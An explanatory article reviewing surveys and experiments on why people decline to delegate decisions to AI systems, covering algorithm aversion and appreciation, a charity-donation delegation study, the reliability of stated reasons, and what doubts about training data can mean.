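# Why people refuse to delegate decisions to AI: doubts about training data, the wish for control, and high stakes

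## What counts as refusing to delegate a decision to AI?

A person delegates a decision to an artificial intelligence (AI) system by letting it choose for them and letting its choice take effect. Many people who could do this decline. Some doubt that the system has learned from enough data, some want to decide and answer for the result themselves, some think the consequences of a mistake would be too serious, and some already know what they want. Psychologists have noted such refusals since the 1950s, when people were reluctant to rely on statistical formulas. The issue has become more practical since companies began to offer AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in a person's apps and accounts, sometimes with little supervision.

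### Delegation, advice and approval

A woman has to travel to a wedding in another city, and an AI agent with access to her calendar, email and bank card offers to arrange the trip. If she lets the agent choose and pay for a flight and a hotel, she has delegated the decision. If it lists a few flights, recommends one and leaves the booking to her, she has received advice. There are also arrangements in between, such as delegation with approval, where the agent fills in the booking but waits for her to confirm it, and delegation with a veto, where it books at once but gives her a day to cancel.

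Approval is harder to classify. The traveller still formally decides, as she does with advice, but in practice a lot depends on whether she reads the booking before approving it. If she compares the flight with two others, the agent has in effect advised her, but if she approves whatever it proposes, the agent decides. A veto is closer to delegation, because the agent's choice stands if she does nothing. She can also split the decision by choosing the flight herself and leaving the hotel to the agent.

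Someone who refuses to delegate a decision to AI may still want its advice. *85% Reject an AI Boss* (Meyers, 2026) reports a July 2026 poll that asked readers of the newsletter Daily Tech Insider how much they would let an agent do on their work computer. Most (72.8%) wanted only suggestions and would click the buttons themselves. Another 23.7% would open selected folders and apps to the agent and keep full logs of its actions, and 3.5% would give it broad access but approve sensitive actions themselves. These three answers account for all respondents, so the poll doesn't measure how many would accept an agent that acts with no check at all.

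Refusing to delegate a decision also requires that it be yours to make. The traveller can plan her trip herself or hand the planning over. The decision on a loan application, however, belongs to the bank. If an applicant objects to the bank's scoring software and gets her way, a loan officer decides instead. Her objection is a complaint about how other people use their power over her, not a refusal to delegate.

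Headlines often confuse refusing to delegate a decision to an AI with refusing to be managed by one. In another of the polls that Meyers reports, 85.4% of readers said they would not work for an AI boss, and in a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,397 US adults in March 2026, 80% were unwilling to work under an AI supervisor that set their tasks and schedules. Both polls concern being managed by an AI, and the same people might happily let an agent book a flight. There is some evidence that a person's role in the decision matters. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) cites an experiment by Freisinger and Schneider on a fictional layoff. The people affected favoured a human decision-maker, while the people making the decision on their own behalf were relatively open to handing it to an AI.

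### Three ways of measuring refusal

Attitude surveys measure general opinions. In the Quinnipiac poll, 76% of respondents said they trusted AI-generated information only some of the time or hardly ever. With a good national sample, a pollster can show how widespread such a view is and, by repeating the question, whether it is changing. But the answers don't show what people do when an agent could save them an hour, and a question about trusting information isn't about delegating a decision.

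Scenario studies come closer to measuring refusal. Researchers ask participants to imagine themselves in a situation, then vary one detail, such as the task or the system's accuracy, to see whether the answers change. Quinnipiac asked one such question about an AI that had proved more accurate than humans at reading medical scans. Even then, 81% of respondents wanted an AI and a human together, 14% wanted a human alone, and 3% wanted the AI alone. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) describes a study in which people strongly preferred human advice about romantic partners but preferred an algorithm's advice about driving directions and the weather. Scenarios can also cover decisions that researchers could not ethically stage in a laboratory, such as emergency surgery. Their weakness is that participants face no consequences for an imagined choice.

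Incentivised experiments attach real consequences to the choice, usually money. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) used a design that many later researchers have borrowed or adapted. In its first study, 361 participants at the University of Pennsylvania played admissions officers and forecast how well real business students had done, using eight facts about each student, such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts. Before ten paid forecasts, each participant chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus, which was $1 for every forecast within five percentiles of the truth. The choice covered all ten rounds and participants could not overrule the model partway through, so choosing the model was delegation in the full sense.

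In this kind of experiment, anyone who rejects a better forecaster can expect a smaller bonus, but the sums are small and the tasks narrow. A bonus for accuracy also requires a correct answer, which the choice of a hotel may not have.

A study's results can depend on whether its choices are real or hypothetical. Sunstein and Gaffe cite a 2024 working paper by Logg and Schlund, which reports that people use algorithmic advice more consistently in real judgments than in hypothetical ones. Hüholt and Szech asked people in Germany and the United States to choose which of two charities would receive a donation, or to hand the choice to an AI or another participant. For some, the donation had a one-in-ten chance of being made, and for the others it was hypothetical. The share delegating to the AI was higher than the share delegating to a human by about 5 percentage points in the hypothetical version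 and about 14 points when the donation could actually be made.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

The best-known term in this literature is "algorithm aversion," from a 2015 paper by Dietvorst and colleagues. They used it for cases where forecasters choose a human over a statistical algorithm even though the algorithm predicts better. They had reason to think this mistake was common, citing an earlier review of 136 studies in which algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average.

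In the strict sense, algorithm aversion means preferring a human decision-maker to an algorithm that does at least as well. Many authors use the term more loosely, for any preference for the human. Sunstein and Gaffe note that people also apply it when nobody knows which performs better, and even when the human performs better and the preference is therefore correct.

The strict sense requires a track record, which exists for bail decisions. Sunstein and Gaffe report research in which algorithms outperformed 90% of judges, but the top 10% of judges outperformed the algorithms. Whether it is a mistake to prefer the judge therefore depends on the judge. Nobody has a comparable record for the traveller and her agent, so calling her algorithm-averse means only that she would rather book the trip herself.

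The 2015 finding was also narrower than a general distrust of algorithms, although later papers have cited it as evidence of one. Participants were put off the model mostly by seeing it make mistakes. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) points out that participants who had not yet seen any performance data either preferred the model or were about evenly split.

Logg and colleagues ran their own experiments and got the opposite result. Most of these measured how people take advice. A participant makes an estimate, sees a piece of advice, and may then revise. The measure is called weight on advice:

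weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Weight on advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, from 0% if they ignore it to 100% if they adopt it completely. In one experiment, participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph and all received the same advice, 163 pounds. Someone who first guessed 143 and then settled on 152 would have moved 9 of a possible 20 pounds, a weight on advice of 45%. The average was 45% among participants who were told the advice came from an algorithm and 30% among those who were told it came from other people.

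The same pattern appeared when participants predicted the chart positions of songs and when they predicted whom a stranger would find attractive. Logg and colleagues named it algorithm appreciation. When they asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, the researchers on average wrongly expected people to favour the human advice.

The effect had limits. When 70 US national security professionals did forecasting tasks, they gave little weight to advice from either source, which made their forecasts less accurate. Weight on advice measures how much people let an algorithm influence a decision they still make themselves, so a person could score high on it without ever delegating anything.

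Later work has mostly tried to establish when each pattern holds. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from two decades of consumer experiments with 76,142 participants. They found a small average aversion to AI, with responses about a fifth of a standard deviation less favourable. They argue that consumer resistance depends heavily on context, is changing quickly, and is often an artifact of how researchers study it. The business school MIT Sloan describes another pooled analysis, of more than 160 studies, in which people preferred AI when they thought it more capable than humans and the task did not call for personal treatment. *In Praise of Computation* (2025) reports that people divide about equally when they make a simple choice between a human and an algorithm across a range of settings. Because the average is near the middle and preferences vary widely by task,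 these findings do not support a general claim that people reject algorithms.

### How often people let agents act alone

Most of those experiments tested a system that forecasts or recommends, but AI agents now also act. For *Agents on a leash* (2026), Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals about their use of agents at work. In late April 2026, 59% of respondents used agents at work, up from 31% in the site's 2025 survey, and daily use had risen from 14% to 37%. Yet 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked them from changing a system without approval.

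People can evidently use AI while supervising it. A programmer who lets an agent write a hundred lines of code and then reads them before accepting them has delegated most of the work but not the decision. The 63% figure also needs careful interpretation, because it combines people who never let an agent run alone with people who occasionally do.

Meyers cites a second survey, with 1,053 responses from people who build AI systems. Among teams that used agents, 65% let them write data only with a human in the loop, and 25% gave them full autonomy to do so. Full delegation is therefore normal practice in some teams, though less common than requiring approval.

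The evidence for consumers is thinner. In May 2026, 62.8% of the Daily Tech Insider readers who answered a poll said they would not let Google's Gemini Spark handle everyday tasks, and 32.1% would hand over only low-stakes chores. In March, 65.4% would not trust Anthropic's Claude to run tasks on their Mac, and 31.5% would allow it only while keeping a close watch. Meyers acknowledges that these are voluntary reader polls and represent neither the newsletter's whole audience nor the public. They also measure only what readers say they would do, and many of those readers had probably never tried the product.

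Many people insist on approving an AI's decisions, but they may need less control than that before they will delegate. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. If people respond to AI agents in the same way, someone who refuses to give an agent full autonomy may be quite close to accepting it, and a modest right to intervene could be enough.

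### Refusing any delegate

A traveller who refuses to let an AI agent book her trip might also refuse an offer from her brother to book it. Her refusal would then be evidence of how she likes to plan trips, not of distrust in AI. To separate these explanations, a researcher has to offer a comparable group a human delegate and compare the refusal rates.

Hüholt and Szech compared people's willingness to delegate a donation decision to an AI and to another person. In both of their studies, more than seven in ten people kept the decision when the delegate on offer was an AI, and more than eight in ten kept it when the delegate was another person. The AI was therefore the more popular delegate, although anyone who saw only the AI figures would probably conclude that people do not trust AI with moral decisions.

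In one experiment by Logg and colleagues, participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus in a task about airline traffic in US states. Of those choosing between an algorithm and another participant, 12% rejected the algorithm, compared with 34% of those choosing between the algorithm and their own estimate. Average confidence in the algorithm was practically the same in both groups, so the additional refusals probably came less from doubts about the algorithm than from people being more attached to their own judgment than to a stranger's.

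Sometimes people object only to a particular algorithm. TWI's *Trust in interactions with AI systems*, a summary of work at a Swiss research institute, describes an experiment with lotteries in which most people were happy to delegate to an algorithm that picked the option with the highest average payoff. Noticeably fewer delegated to an algorithm that tried to imitate their own earlier choices.

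Some refusals may have little to do with the AI. In an experiment in *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, participants divided $10 between themselves and a recipient, and could involve ChatGPT in the decision if they accepted a much longer session. About 35% did. Some of the other 65% may have declined just to finish sooner.

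## What reasons do people give, and can they be taken at face value?

Several researchers have asked people for their reasons, but most of the published answers either come from people who did delegate to AI or address a different question, such as whether anyone should build a certain AI system at all. The donation experiment by Hüholt and Szech is the most useful of these studies because its participants made a real choice and the researchers also collected ratings that help to test the reasons people gave.

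### A real choice between two charities

Hüholt and Szech ran two online studies with 5,639 participants in total. Each participant read about two charities that prevent deaths among young children. Five dollars for the Against Malaria Foundation would buy a mosquito net for one child, and seven dollars for Helen Keller International would buy vitamin A for seven children. The malaria charity was the default, so doing nothing for 20 seconds counted as choosing it. The choice did not affect participants' pay.

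Before they reached the choice, a random half of participants could delegate it to an AI, and the other half could delegate it to another participant. Anyone who delegated skipped the decision and never learned which charity received the money. The researchers deliberately told participants nothing about how the AI worked, how well it chose or what data it had learned from. The AI was a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, and it was trained on the choices of participants who had decided for themselves.

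Study 1 had 800 participants, mostly students. Of those who could delegate to the AI, 17% did, compared with 6.75% of those who could delegate to another participant. Study 2's samples matched the German and US populations by age and gender, and the US sample also matched by ethnicity. A larger share delegated in Study 2, 27.8% to the AI and 18.3% to another participant. Most people in every group still made the decision themselves.

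Half the participants in Study 1 saw a more unpleasant version, in which they had to choose which of two donation vouchers to destroy. Hüholt and Szech expected this to increase delegation, especially to the AI, but it made no significant difference. In this version, 16.2% delegated to the AI, compared with 17.7% in the ordinary one.

How hard people found the choice mattered more. In Study 1, 9.8% of those who called it very easy had delegated it, compared with 23.7% of those who called it very difficult. In Study 2 the figures were 16.8% and 41.0%. People who struggle with a decision therefore seem more willing to delegate it, although most still kept it. This is only a correlation, and participants rated the difficulty after they had chosen, so those who delegated may have called the decision difficult partly to explain their choice.

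### The reasons offered afterwards

In Study 1, participants explained their choices in their own words. Ninety-five people had delegated, 68 to the AI and 27 to another participant. Among those who chose the AI, 44% wrote that it would make a better decision, 32% that the decision was difficult or that they had no clear preference, and 19% that they wanted to hand over responsibility. Among those who chose another participant, only one wrote that they expected a better decision, while 44% wrote that they wanted to hand over responsibility.

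Hüholt and Szech turned the recurring themes into a list for Study 2. Delegators could tick as many of these as they liked:

- The delegate would make a better decision.
- The decision was too difficult, or they had no clear preference.
- They had too little information.
- They wanted to hand over responsibility.
- They wanted to keep things simple and not deal with the decision any further.

They could also write in a reason of their own.

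People who had kept the decision could tick the opposites of these reasons. The published instructions don't give the exact wording, but the opposites would include having a clear preference, having enough information and wanting to keep responsibility. The article tabulates only the delegators' reasons, and so does Hüholt (2026), *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, the doctoral dissertation that reprints the study. Neither reports how often refusers ticked each reason, which leaves out about 3,700 people in Study 2 alone. Someone could probably count their answers from the article's replication data.

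Even a full count would leave gaps, because the list had no reason about the data the AI had learned from or the consequences of a mistake. The reason about information concerned what the participant knew, not what the AI knew. The list also combined difficulty and the lack of a clear preference in a single box, although one can occur without the other. A donor may find the choice painful and still know which charity she wants, or find it easy because she doesn't care which one gets the money.

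Only part of what the refusers wrote in Study 1 is available, because Hüholt and Szech sorted their responses by the charity people chose. Supporters of the malaria charity wrote that malaria kills more people or that a net lasts for years. Supporters of the vitamin charity often wrote that seven children are more than one. One participant wrote, "I did not delegate the decision because I wanted to decide myself," which the researchers filed under "Other." Many refusers could evidently say why they favoured a charity, but a table of those reasons can't show how many people would have kept the decision without a favourite.

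### What other surveys asked

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, came closer to asking refusers directly. They surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. Each respondent considered nine tasks, one from each area of life, such as booking travel, keeping a journal or managing subscriptions, and said how much of the task an AI should do. In about a third of the 2,601 answers, the respondent wanted the AI to do little or nothing. Those respondents then saw eight possible reasons:

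- A mistake would be too serious.
- They wanted more human judgment or oversight.
- They worried about how their data would be used.
- They were uncomfortable sharing the information required.
- The task needed human understanding or empathy.
- The task felt too personal.
- They enjoyed doing it.
- Automation would bring little benefit.

This list includes stakes, which the donation study left out, but omits training data, keeping responsibility and already knowing what one wants. Wheeler and colleagues do not report how often people chose each reason. They do report written answers about how an AI should do a task, but only from respondents who wanted at least some AI involvement. In 8.8% of 2,156 usable answers, the respondent explicitly kept the right to review, approve or overrule. One wrote that an AI arranging appointments should "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment."

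In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave people much smaller tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medalist, with a chatbot on the same page. In one of their studies, 592 participants explained why they had or hadn't used it. Those who hadn't said they were quicker alone, found it easier, preferred to think for themselves, didn't trust AI or didn't know it well. The researchers grouped these reasons but did not count them. One participant wrote, "If I am confident of an answer there is no point in using AI." That is close to having a clear preference, though a sum has a correct answer, which a choice between charities may not have.

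*If AI Can Do It, It Should?* (2026) surveyed 17 science and engineering students, who resisted delegating personal and socially meaningful tasks. For health and civic decisions, where stakes are high, they saw the benefit of AI analysis but emphasized human judgment, accountability and oversight. The sample is too small to show how common these views are.

Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, counted people's reasons, but asked about developing AI systems rather than delegating decisions to them. They described systems such as an AI lawyer or an AI nutrition adviser to 197 people and asked whether each should be developed. Participants explained their answer and then named a condition that would change their mind. In 53.3% of answers, the condition concerned how the system functions, including errors, bias and privacy. Effects on society, such as lost jobs,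 came up in 42.3%, and the way people use the system in 31.8%. A language model sorted the answers, and its agreement with people's labels on 100 of them ranged from moderate to almost perfect, depending on the category.

People can think a system should exist without wanting to use it. Judging from the averages that Mun and colleagues report, about 63% of participants thought an AI telemarketer should be developed, but only about 46% would use one. People may also oppose a product because of job losses, yet happily use it themselves. The percentages therefore can't be treated as reasons for keeping a decision rather than delegating it to AI.

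The table below keeps the questions apart. Percentages within a study can add up to more than 100, because people could give several reasons.

| Reason | Study | Sample and question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The delegate would decide better | Hüholt and Szech, Study 1 | Why they delegated: 68 to an AI, 27 to a person | 44.1% (AI), 3.7% (person) |
| Difficult or uncertain, or no clear preference | Hüholt and Szech, Study 1 | Same | 32.4% (AI), 51.9% (person) |
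| To hand over responsibility | Hüholt and Szech, Study 1 | Same | 19.1% (AI), 44.4% (person) |
| Too little information | Hüholt and Szech, Study 1 | Same | 10.3% (AI), 18.5% (person) |
| Opposites of the delegators' reasons, including a clear preference and keeping responsibility | Hüholt and Szech, Study 2 | Why they kept the decision: about 3,700 people | Not reported |
| Serious mistakes, human judgment, privacy, enjoyment and others | Wheeler and colleagues | Why an AI should do little or none of a task: about a third of 2,601 answers | Not reported |
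| To review, approve or overrule | Wheeler and colleagues | How an AI should do a task: 2,156 answers from people open to some AI | 8.8% |
| Quicker alone, preference for thinking, distrust and others | Yu and colleagues | Why they did small tasks without a chatbot: participants in a study of 592 | Not reported |
| How the system functions | Mun and colleagues | What would change their mind about developing a system: 197 people | 53.3% |
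| Effects on society | Mun and colleagues | Same | 42.3% |
| How people use the system | Mun and colleagues | Same | 31.8% |

None of these studies treats doubts about training data as a separate reason or counts how many refusers cited responsibility, stakes or a clear preference. The most detailed percentages come from 95 people who chose the AI, and we can't reverse their answers to work out why others refused. If 19% of those who chose the AI wanted to be rid of responsibility, we can't infer what share of refusers wanted to keep it.

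### Do stated worries predict refusal?

Researchers can also study people's reasons without asking for them directly, by having people rate a task in several ways and checking which ratings go with a willingness to delegate it. Wheeler and colleagues did this with a statistical model that held the other ratings constant. Trust in the AI had by far the strongest link to delegation. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale went with about half a point more delegation. People who worried that automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling wanted somewhat less of it.

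Concern about privacy had no independent link to delegation, even though two of the eight reasons on the researchers' list were about personal information. A task's effect on other people's well-being had no independent link either. An older survey, *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019), found a similar pattern in 992 responses about 100 tasks. Trust had the strongest correlation with willingness to delegate, and ratings of risk had no significant correlation with it.

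Concerns about privacy and risk may still affect whether people delegate. For example, a worry about privacy may reduce trust, which may then reduce delegation, and a model that holds trust constant would not show that effect. Trust also explains fairly little, because saying you trust an AI to complete a task is nearly the same as saying you would let it. And since both surveys asked about imagined delegation, they compared one self-report with another.

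"Difficulty" can also mean different things. Lubars and Tan found that people were less willing to delegate tasks that called for social skills or creativity, which they counted as forms of difficulty. In the donation study, people who found the decision difficult delegated more. These results are compatible, because a task may be difficult in a way that makes an AI look unsuitable, like comforting a friend, or in a way that makes a person want to avoid it, like choosing between two groups of sick children.

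### Causes that people are unlikely to name

Sunstein and Gaffe list five causes of algorithm aversion. People want to make their own choices. They have a negative moral or emotional reaction to judgment by algorithms. They believe that some human experts know things an algorithm doesn't. They don't know why algorithms perform well. And they react more strongly to an algorithm's mistakes than to a person's.

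Several of these appear in similar form in the surveys. The wish for agency resembles the wish to keep responsibility. The moral reaction can be seen in what Mun and colleagues call rule-based reasoning, which appeals to a principle instead of costs and benefits. This reasoning was most common for an AI elementary school teacher, appearing in 30% of answers, and one participant wrote that "a human touch is 100% necessary." The belief in special human knowledge is close to the wish for human judgment that Wheeler and colleagues list.

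The other two reasons are harder to find in a survey. People rarely realize that they don't understand why algorithms do well, so they can't give that as a reason. Someone who forgives her doctor's mistakes more readily than a program's will probably say that the program is unreliable, and may believe it. A survey would then record her answer as distrust, without showing the double standard behind it.

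Some stated reasons, such as enjoying a task, expecting little benefit from automation or having a clear preference, don't fit Sunstein and Gaffe's five causes. Those causes are meant to explain why people prefer a human to an algorithm, but a donor who already knows which charity she wants doesn't need either to choose for her.

### Can people report why they decided?

The best-known argument for doubting the reasons people give comes from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) reviews experiments in which something clearly influenced people's behaviour, but they did not mention it, or denied it, when asked. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's own experiments, passers-by chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one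 on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the researchers suggested it.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little direct access to the causes of their choices. When asked for a reason, people infer a plausible one from common ideas about why people do things, rather than by observing their own minds. The reason they give is sometimes correct, but outsiders who only hear a description of the situation often suggest the same one. On this view, "I wanted to take responsibility" is weak evidence about why someone chose to make a donation decision themselves, because most people would guess that reason.

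Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson's test was unfair, because the evidence that position mattered came from comparing many people's choices, which no single participant could do. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can report fairly accurately what they are attending to during a task, and that errors arise mostly when researchers ask afterwards for causes and generalizations. Ben Newell and David Shanks reexamined the stocking experiment in 2014. They argued that if people inspected the pairs from left to right and compared each with the one before, position may have affected them only through those comparisons, so a person who denied choosing by position could have been telling the truth.

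These replies are a reason to trust some answers more than others. A donor who had already settled on the malaria charity was aware of that preference, so she can probably report it. She can also report that she thinks a mistake would be serious. It is harder for her to know whether she would have delegated without these thoughts, because she was never in that situation. Yet "I declined because I had a clear preference" implies that she would have delegated without one.

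When and how researchers ask also matters. Hüholt and Szech asked after the decision, and in Study 2 they supplied the possible answers. They warn that these answers show how delegators rationalize their decisions, not what drove them. Wheeler and colleagues asked about imagined tasks, so their respondents had no actual decision to explain.

People's predictions about themselves can be wrong too. Yu and colleagues asked one group whether they would prefer to do small tasks alone or with AI, and gave another group the same tasks with a chatbot available. The first group chose AI for 33% of tasks, while the second used it for 47%. Hardly anyone in the first group said they would want AI's help finding another word for "enjoy," but 54% of the second group used it for that. Some of this gap may come from the method, because the groups contained mostly different people and a single message to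 the chatbot counted as use, even if the person was just checking an answer. Still, surveys that ask what people would do may overstate how often they refuse AI.

Speed was a common reason in that research, both among people who had used the chatbot and among those who hadn't. They couldn't all be right about the easy tasks, which took 60 seconds on average without AI and 70 seconds with it. But people who used AI to save time may have described their motive correctly and been wrong only about whether the chatbot was faster. Similarly, a person's stated reason for refusing AI may be insincere, or it may rest on a false belief.

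Habit also played a part. Yu and colleagues had some participants do two tasks with AI and others do two alone. On the next two tasks, where everyone could choose, the first group used AI 44.5% of the time and the second 27.7%. A few people noticed something like this in themselves, including one who explained that they were "already using the chatbot." Nobody counted the answers, so it is unclear how many of those affected knew it.

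### Signs of self-justification

Hüholt and Szech looked for evidence that people adjust their opinion of AI to suit a decision. All participants in Study 2 rated their agreement with three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree): that an AI could make a better decision between the two donations than they could, that it could make a high-quality decision in a situation like this, and that AI can make good moral decisions. The researchers compared the ratings from the real and hypothetical versions of the decision.

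The average rating was 2.81 when people could delegate a real decision to an AI and 2.63 when the decision was hypothetical. When the delegate was another participant, it was 2.47 in both cases. The researchers assigned people to these groups at random, so the groups should have started with about the same opinions of AI. Something about facing a real decision that an AI could take seems to have raised the ratings.

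Hüholt and Szech read this as self-justification. A person who wants to avoid a hard decision needs a respectable reason for handing it over. Participants knew little about this AI, so they could easily believe that it would choose well. That would also explain why so many delegators in Study 1 expected a better decision from the AI, though they had no information to support this. Since the AI had learned from other participants' choices, there was little reason to expect it to choose better than a participant would.

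Participants' ratings of the AI's capacity for feelings such as compassion and guilt followed the same pattern. When the AI was available, the ratings were 1.83 in the real decision and 1.70 in the hypothetical one. Ratings of its ability to think and plan did not change significantly. The researchers point out that people tend to want emotional capacity in a moral decision-maker, so delegators would have most reason to exaggerate this quality.

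The effects are small, however, and self-justification is not the only possible cause. The rise from 2.63 to 2.81 is under a fifth of a standard deviation, and even the higher average is below the midpoint of the scale. Participants in the real version also learned that researchers were willing to let an AI direct actual donations, which some may have taken as a sign that the AI was competent. The experiment can't rule this out, because everyone who faced a real decision also received that hint.

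Participants rated how much they wanted to be responsible for the decision, how responsible they felt and how strongly they felt obliged to make it. Going by the published estimates, these ratings averaged about 4.1 out of 5 among people who kept the decision when they could have used the AI, and about 3.1 among those who gave it to the AI. When the delegate was another participant, the averages were about 4.0 and 3.2. People who delegated therefore reported a lower sense of responsibility, and the gap was somewhat larger with the AI. Hüholt and Szech acknowledge that people who want less responsibility may delegate more, or that delegating may make people feel less responsible.

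People in Study 1 may have underreported the wish to hand over responsibility, since wanting a better decision is a more flattering reason to give. Those who chose the AI mentioned handing over responsibility less than half as often as those who chose a person, yet in Study 2 delegating to the AI was associated with a larger drop in responsibility than delegating to a person. The two studies used different samples, so this comparison is only suggestive. But delegators in Study 2 also cited handing over responsibility as a reason more often when the decision was hypothetical, and the researchers suggest that people admit this more readily when nothing depends on it.

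The donation study shows no clear sign that people who refuse to delegate justify themselves in the same way, by talking the AI down to make keeping the decision look sensible. People who kept the decision rated AI's moral ability at about 2.4 whether they had turned down an AI or a person. These low ratings are consistent with refusing out of genuine doubt about AI. They don't prove that doubt was the cause, since people who had turned down a human rated AI about as low, and their opinion of AI can't explain that refusal.

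Refusers may also protect their opinions by avoiding explanations of an AI's decisions. In separate experiments in her dissertation, Hüholt showed people an AI's decision and let them choose whether to read an explanation. Most wanted one, but people who were motivated to defend their existing views wanted it less, particularly when the AI had disagreed with them. These participants weren't deciding whether to delegate, but the result suggests some caution about people who say they refuse because they don't know how an AI decides, since some of them may prefer not to know.

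### Changing one factor instead of asking

Experimenters can usually test a stated reason without relying on people to know their own motives. If people refuse because of some feature of the situation, fewer should refuse once that feature is gone. An experimenter can remove it for a random half of the participants and compare how many refuse in each group. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, so a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the change.

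Hüholt and Szech tested whether people declined to delegate to another participant because they didn't want to burden a stranger with a hard choice. Many people would probably have chosen this reason if a survey had offered it. In an additional study with 592 people, the researchers told some participants that the stranger had already decided and would not have to do anything more. Delegation to a person was 11.0% without this assurance and 11.6% with it, while 18.6% delegated to the AI. Concern for the stranger therefore explained little or none of the refusal.

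Comparing real and hypothetical decisions tests whether people want responsibility. They should delegate more when the decision is real if they mostly want to escape responsibility, and less if they mostly want to keep it. Delegation to the AI rose from 25.9% in the hypothetical version to 29.7% in the real one, while delegation to another participant fell from 20.7% to 15.9%. The researchers had not expected the fall, and suggest that when the alternative is another person, people may feel that if a human is going to decide, it should be them. The two changes almost cancel out, so averaging the results for both delegates would have made it seem that responsibility made no difference.

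Asking participants directly would hardly have produced this result, because each saw only one version with one kind of delegate. The result also casts doubt on people's claim that they refused the AI in order to take responsibility, because making the decision real increased demand for the AI in the group as a whole. The claim may still be true of many individuals.

Experiments also have weaknesses. A change meant to affect one factor may affect others. In the hypothetical version, people who declined to delegate knew they would not have to choose a charity afterwards, so the real version added effort as well as responsibility. An experiment also measures an average for a group, so it can't show why a particular person refused. And the effect it measures may be small compared with the overall rate of refusal. About 74% of people declined to delegate to the AI when nothing was at stake and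 about 70% when the donation could be real, so most of the refusal must have had other causes.

Finding those causes still depends partly on asking people, because an experimenter can only change factors that someone has thought of. The list of reasons in Study 2 came from what participants wrote in Study 1, and each reason could be tested in its own experiment. For example, a researcher could ask people which charity they prefer before mentioning any delegate, then see whether those with a firm answer refuse more often. Economists already do something similar for the wish to decide. They measure how much expected gain people give up to keep a choice, which they call the control premium. Reasons differ in what would remove them, and knowing what would change a person's mind may be more useful than knowing which reason she selected in a survey.

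## Was the system trained on enough data?

Someone who won't let an AI decide because it "doesn't have enough data" could mean several things. The system may have learned from too few examples. It may have plenty of examples but few that resemble the case at hand. Its examples may be biased or out of date. Or it may have plenty of data about people in general but almost none about the person refusing. More data would fix only some of these problems. In the donation experiment, Hüholt and Szech told participants nothing about the AI's training data, so a doubtful donor could have had any of these four problems in mind and had no way to check.

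### Four meanings of "not enough data"

An AI system trained on only a few examples can learn a coincidence as if it were a pattern. Suppose a lender trains a program on 40 past loans, and the three borrowers who failed to repay all applied on a Tuesday. The program may then treat Tuesday applicants as risky. With 40,000 loans, the coincidence would probably disappear. Doubting that there was enough data is reasonable when a small firm has built a program from its own records. The doubt is much less plausible for a general-purpose language model, which has learned from more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. A user can ask how many examples the developer used, but it is more useful to ask how the system did on examples kept out of training, because a program that has learned coincidences does well on its training examples and badly on new ones.

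**The training data may include too few cases like the user's.** A million flight bookings could include hardly any by people who travel with a powered wheelchair. This matters if the unusual feature changes the right answer, as a wheelchair does by making a 40-minute connection a bad idea. An unusual surname doesn't affect which flight is best. The agent also needs information about the traveller, and if nobody tells it about the wheelchair, training on a million more bookings won't help. The traveller can therefore check whether the agent has the relevant fact and whether the developer has published separate results for cases like hers.

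**Biased or outdated data.** *In AI We Trust?* (Ashoori and Weisz, 2019) asked people about an AI that had learned to set prison sentences from historical records. One participant objected that "what you're bound to get is history repeating itself." The objection is sound, because such a system learns what judges did, which may differ from what they should have done. An ordinary accuracy test may not reveal the problem, because if the test cases come from the same records, the system is marked correct whenever it agrees with a biased judge. Adding more of these records would only reinforce the bias. Old data causes a similar problem, for example when an agent has learned about a hotel that has since closed. Users can ask where the examples came from, when they end, who decided what counted as a right answer, and whether the agent looks up current information before it acts.

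People may doubt that an AI agent has enough data about them. For a traveller planning a wedding trip, the right hotel may simply be the one she would like best. An agent can have data on every hotel in the city but none showing that she would walk a mile to avoid a noisy street. This doubt is strongest when tastes differ widely and the agent has no information about hers. She can test the agent by describing a few of her past trips and asking it to guess which hotel she chose.

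### Why tested accuracy is a better guide than the amount of data

Users want to know how well a system works, and the number of training examples is only loosely related to that. Extra examples usually help less as they accumulate, and near-copies of existing examples add very little. A large dataset may also contain irrelevant or incorrect examples. Testing the system on new cases measures the combined effect of the data's quantity and quality, along with any mistakes the developer made.

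A test result can itself rest on too little data, though. Suppose a program gets 18 out of 20 new cases right. Its score is 90%, but with so few cases it may have been lucky or unlucky. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of such tests. One common method, the Wilson interval, uses the score p, the number of test cases n and a constant z, which is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

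interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.9 and n = 20, this gives 0.836 ± 0.137, or about 70% to 97%. If the program had got 1,800 out of 2,000 right, the score would still be 90%, but the interval would be about 89% to 91%. Someone who gets 80% of such cases right herself could conclude from the larger test, but not from the smaller one, that the program is better than she is.

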